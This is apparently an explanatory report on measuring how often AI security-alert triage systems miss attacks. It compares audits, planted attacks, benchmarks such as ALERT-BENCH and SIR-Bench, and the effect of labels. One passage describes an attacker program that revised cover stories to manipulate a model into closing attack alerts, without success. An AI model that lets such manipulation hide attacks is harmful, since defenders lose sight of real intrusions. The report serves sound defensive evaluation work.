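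Investigators discover some misses only when an attack has done damage and they trace it back to a closed alert. This is strong evidence that the verdict was wrong, but it often comes late. Wei and colleagues cite a 2025 IBM report that puts the time to identify and contain a breach at 241 days. By then, the vendor may have replaced the model that made the mistake. Investigators will never trace some attacks to an email, and a criminal who steals a password may not use it for years.

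| Method | Misses it reveals | Misses it overlooks | Cost in the email example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of 300 closed emails | Common ones, including unexpected kinds | Rare attacks, and any that also fool the reviewers | 9 to 12 hours, plus a second check of flagged emails |
| 100 planted attacks | Those like the planted ones | Kinds of attack nobody thought to plant | Preparing the emails, and analysts' time on those the AI flags |
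| Independent detector | Those visible in evidence the AI didn't use | Those both detectors miss | A second product, and time to review its alerts |
| Later incidents | Those that caused noticeable harm | Those nobody discovers or traces back | The damage, and months of delay |

A team with little time could start with a small random audit, because it is the only one of these methods that can estimate the overall miss rate without waiting for damage or relying on another detector.

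### ALERT-BENCH and AIDA

In a benchmark, researchers know the right verdict for every alert, so they can count the misses. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduced one such benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, in October 2026. It contains 225 attack alerts and 1,022 harmless ones. The researchers tested five ways of organising an AI investigation, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The best design, which made up to three searches and then gave a verdict, missed 91 attack alerts, or 40.4%. The other four, which searched for longer, voted among several investigations or reviewed their own answers, missed up to 70.2%.

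Empty search results explain many of the misses. When a design called ReAct found no records about an attack alert, it dismissed the alert 98.6% of the time, compared with 30.3% when it found records. An empty result may mean only that the AI searched the wrong machine or time period. This mistake was easy to miss because most dismissals after an empty search were correct. Across all five designs, investigations that found nothing led to 937 dismissals of harmless alerts and 211 dismissals of attacks. An analyst who saw mostly the harmless cases might conclude that an empty search was a good reason to close an alert.

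The five designs also show why detectors need to be independent if they are to catch what the others miss. All five missed the same 26 attacks. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all five would have missed at most about nine of the same attacks, given how often each design missed one. The designs used the same model and search tools, so it isn't surprising that they often failed together.

The researchers then built AIDA, which uses separate AIs to investigate, challenge and decide. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0% for the other designs, and cost about 11 cents per alert.

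The independent challenge seems to have reduced AIDA's false alarms rather than its missed attacks. The deciding AI overturned 31 proposals, all of them false alarms. It never overturned a proposal to dismiss a real attack, so the investigator had already recognised every attack that AIDA caught. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigator working alone missed four, the same as the full system, while the challenge and final decision reduced false alarms from five to one. The lower miss rate more likely comes from the investigator's instructions, which treat an empty search as a gap in the evidence. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack.

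In the benchmark, two detection rules, both for web server error messages, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have beaten AIDA without investigating anything.

| Method | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the five earlier designs | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
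| AIDA | 7 (3.1%) | 12 |
| Escalating on the two rules alone | 5 (2.2%) | 0 |

Nobody could have chosen those rules without knowing the answers, and they would not work in every network. But the result shows that AIDA's score comes almost entirely from web scanning. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts about web scanning, but only one of the five about other stages of the attack. In a second simulated attack, which included data theft and password cracking, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. That is more encouraging, but with so few alerts the true rate could be as low as 76%.

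### A much higher score on SIR-Bench

Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) report in *SIR-Bench* that an agent built by Amazon Web Services missed 14 of 475 attacks, a detection rate of 97.1%. They took 129 patterns from real incident records, recreated them in test cloud environments by carrying out the attackers' actions, and used a language model to produce variations. Security engineers labelled each case.

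The difference from ALERT-BENCH does not mean that Amazon's agent is better than the others, because the two benchmarks use different alerts and models. Attacks made up 60% of the cases in SIR-Bench, compared with 18% in ALERT-BENCH. Amazon's agent also wrongly escalated 85 of the 319 harmless cases. In a sense, it bought its low miss rate with false alarms. If it performed equally well on the 10,000 emails, the results would look like this:

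| | Attacks missed, of 1,200 | Harmless emails flagged, of 8,800 | Emails for analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and precision of 80% | 240 | 240 | 1,200 |
| Amazon's rates on SIR-Bench | 35 | 2,340 | 3,505 |

Analysts would have almost three times as many emails to review, two-thirds of them harmless. An audit of 300 closed emails would contain only one or two missed attacks, and about one audit in five would contain none.

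Begimher and colleagues estimate that human analysts detect 85 to 90% of attacks, but this figure comes from operational records, not from the same test cases. It can also only count attacks that somebody eventually discovered, so the analysts' true detection rate may be lower.

### Limiting what the AI may close

A SOC can also reduce misses by restricting which alerts the AI can close. Canale first let two Google models close any alert they judged harmless. Both removed about 90% of the false alarms. But of the 39 attacks that the earlier detection software had found, the smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, closed every alert for 17, and Gemini 4 did so for 12.

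Canale then improved the detection software and added fixed rules that applied before the model saw an alert. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts. The model could close other alerts only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9. In three simulated periods, the software found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts connected to attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. In three further periods, it lost 4 of 23 such attacks.

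The rules also limit what an attacker can achieve by manipulating the model. An attacker program tried to hide seven attacks, revising its cover stories after each failure, and hid none of them. With only seven attacks tested, however, the true success rate could be as high as about 35%.

The complete system found only 17% of attacks whose types Canale had left out when tuning the detection rules. In a related test, the detection software alone found 30% of such attacks, so most of them never raised an alert. An audit of closed alerts can't find these attacks, so a SOC has to look for them by searching its raw records or running test attacks from start to finish.

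### What counts as a miss

All these methods depend on someone deciding which items are malicious. Suppose 300 of the closed emails in the example are misleading sales offers. If the SOC counts them as harmless, the AI has missed 240 attacks and its recall is 80%. If the SOC counts them as malicious, the AI has missed 540 attacks and its recall is 64%, even though its verdicts are the same.

"Harmless" labels are often especially weak, because they may mean only that nobody found anything wrong. In ALERT-BENCH, an alert counts as harmless if it doesn't match a recorded step of the simulated attack. The labels for REFINE come from analysts' everyday decisions, so attacks the analysts missed can be labeled harmless. *When "Benign" Is Unverified* (Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026) examines a collection of computer memory recordings in which "benign" meant that someone had made the recording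 without the malware. A simple set of detection rules flagged every recording labeled benign. Legitimate security software can trigger the same rules, so this doesn't prove that any of those computers was infected. But nobody had checked whether they were, so a detector's score on the collection shows how well it agrees with the labels, not how well it finds malware.

*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) shows how large the effect of labels can be. It reports a September audit of detectors that connect a computer's programs, files and network connections into a graph and look for signs of attack. One of these, MAGIC, had a precision of 0.944 on a standard recording when scored against the list of malicious items published with another detector, ThreaTrace. When scored against the list from a third detector, Orthrus, the same alarms had a precision below 0.001. Much of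 the difference comes from the length of the lists. For this recording, ThreaTrace's list has 12,852 items and Orthrus's has 46.

The counting method can affect a detector's score as much as the labels do. ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms on the same recording, and only seven were on its own list of malicious items, a precision of 0.7%. Its published scoring method gives 93.8%, because it also counts malicious items close to an alarm in the graph as detected and ignores false alarms close to a malicious item. Moon and colleagues do not decide which list is correct. A buyer comparing two detectors would need to score both with the same list and counting method, and have someone check whether the items on that list were part of an attack.
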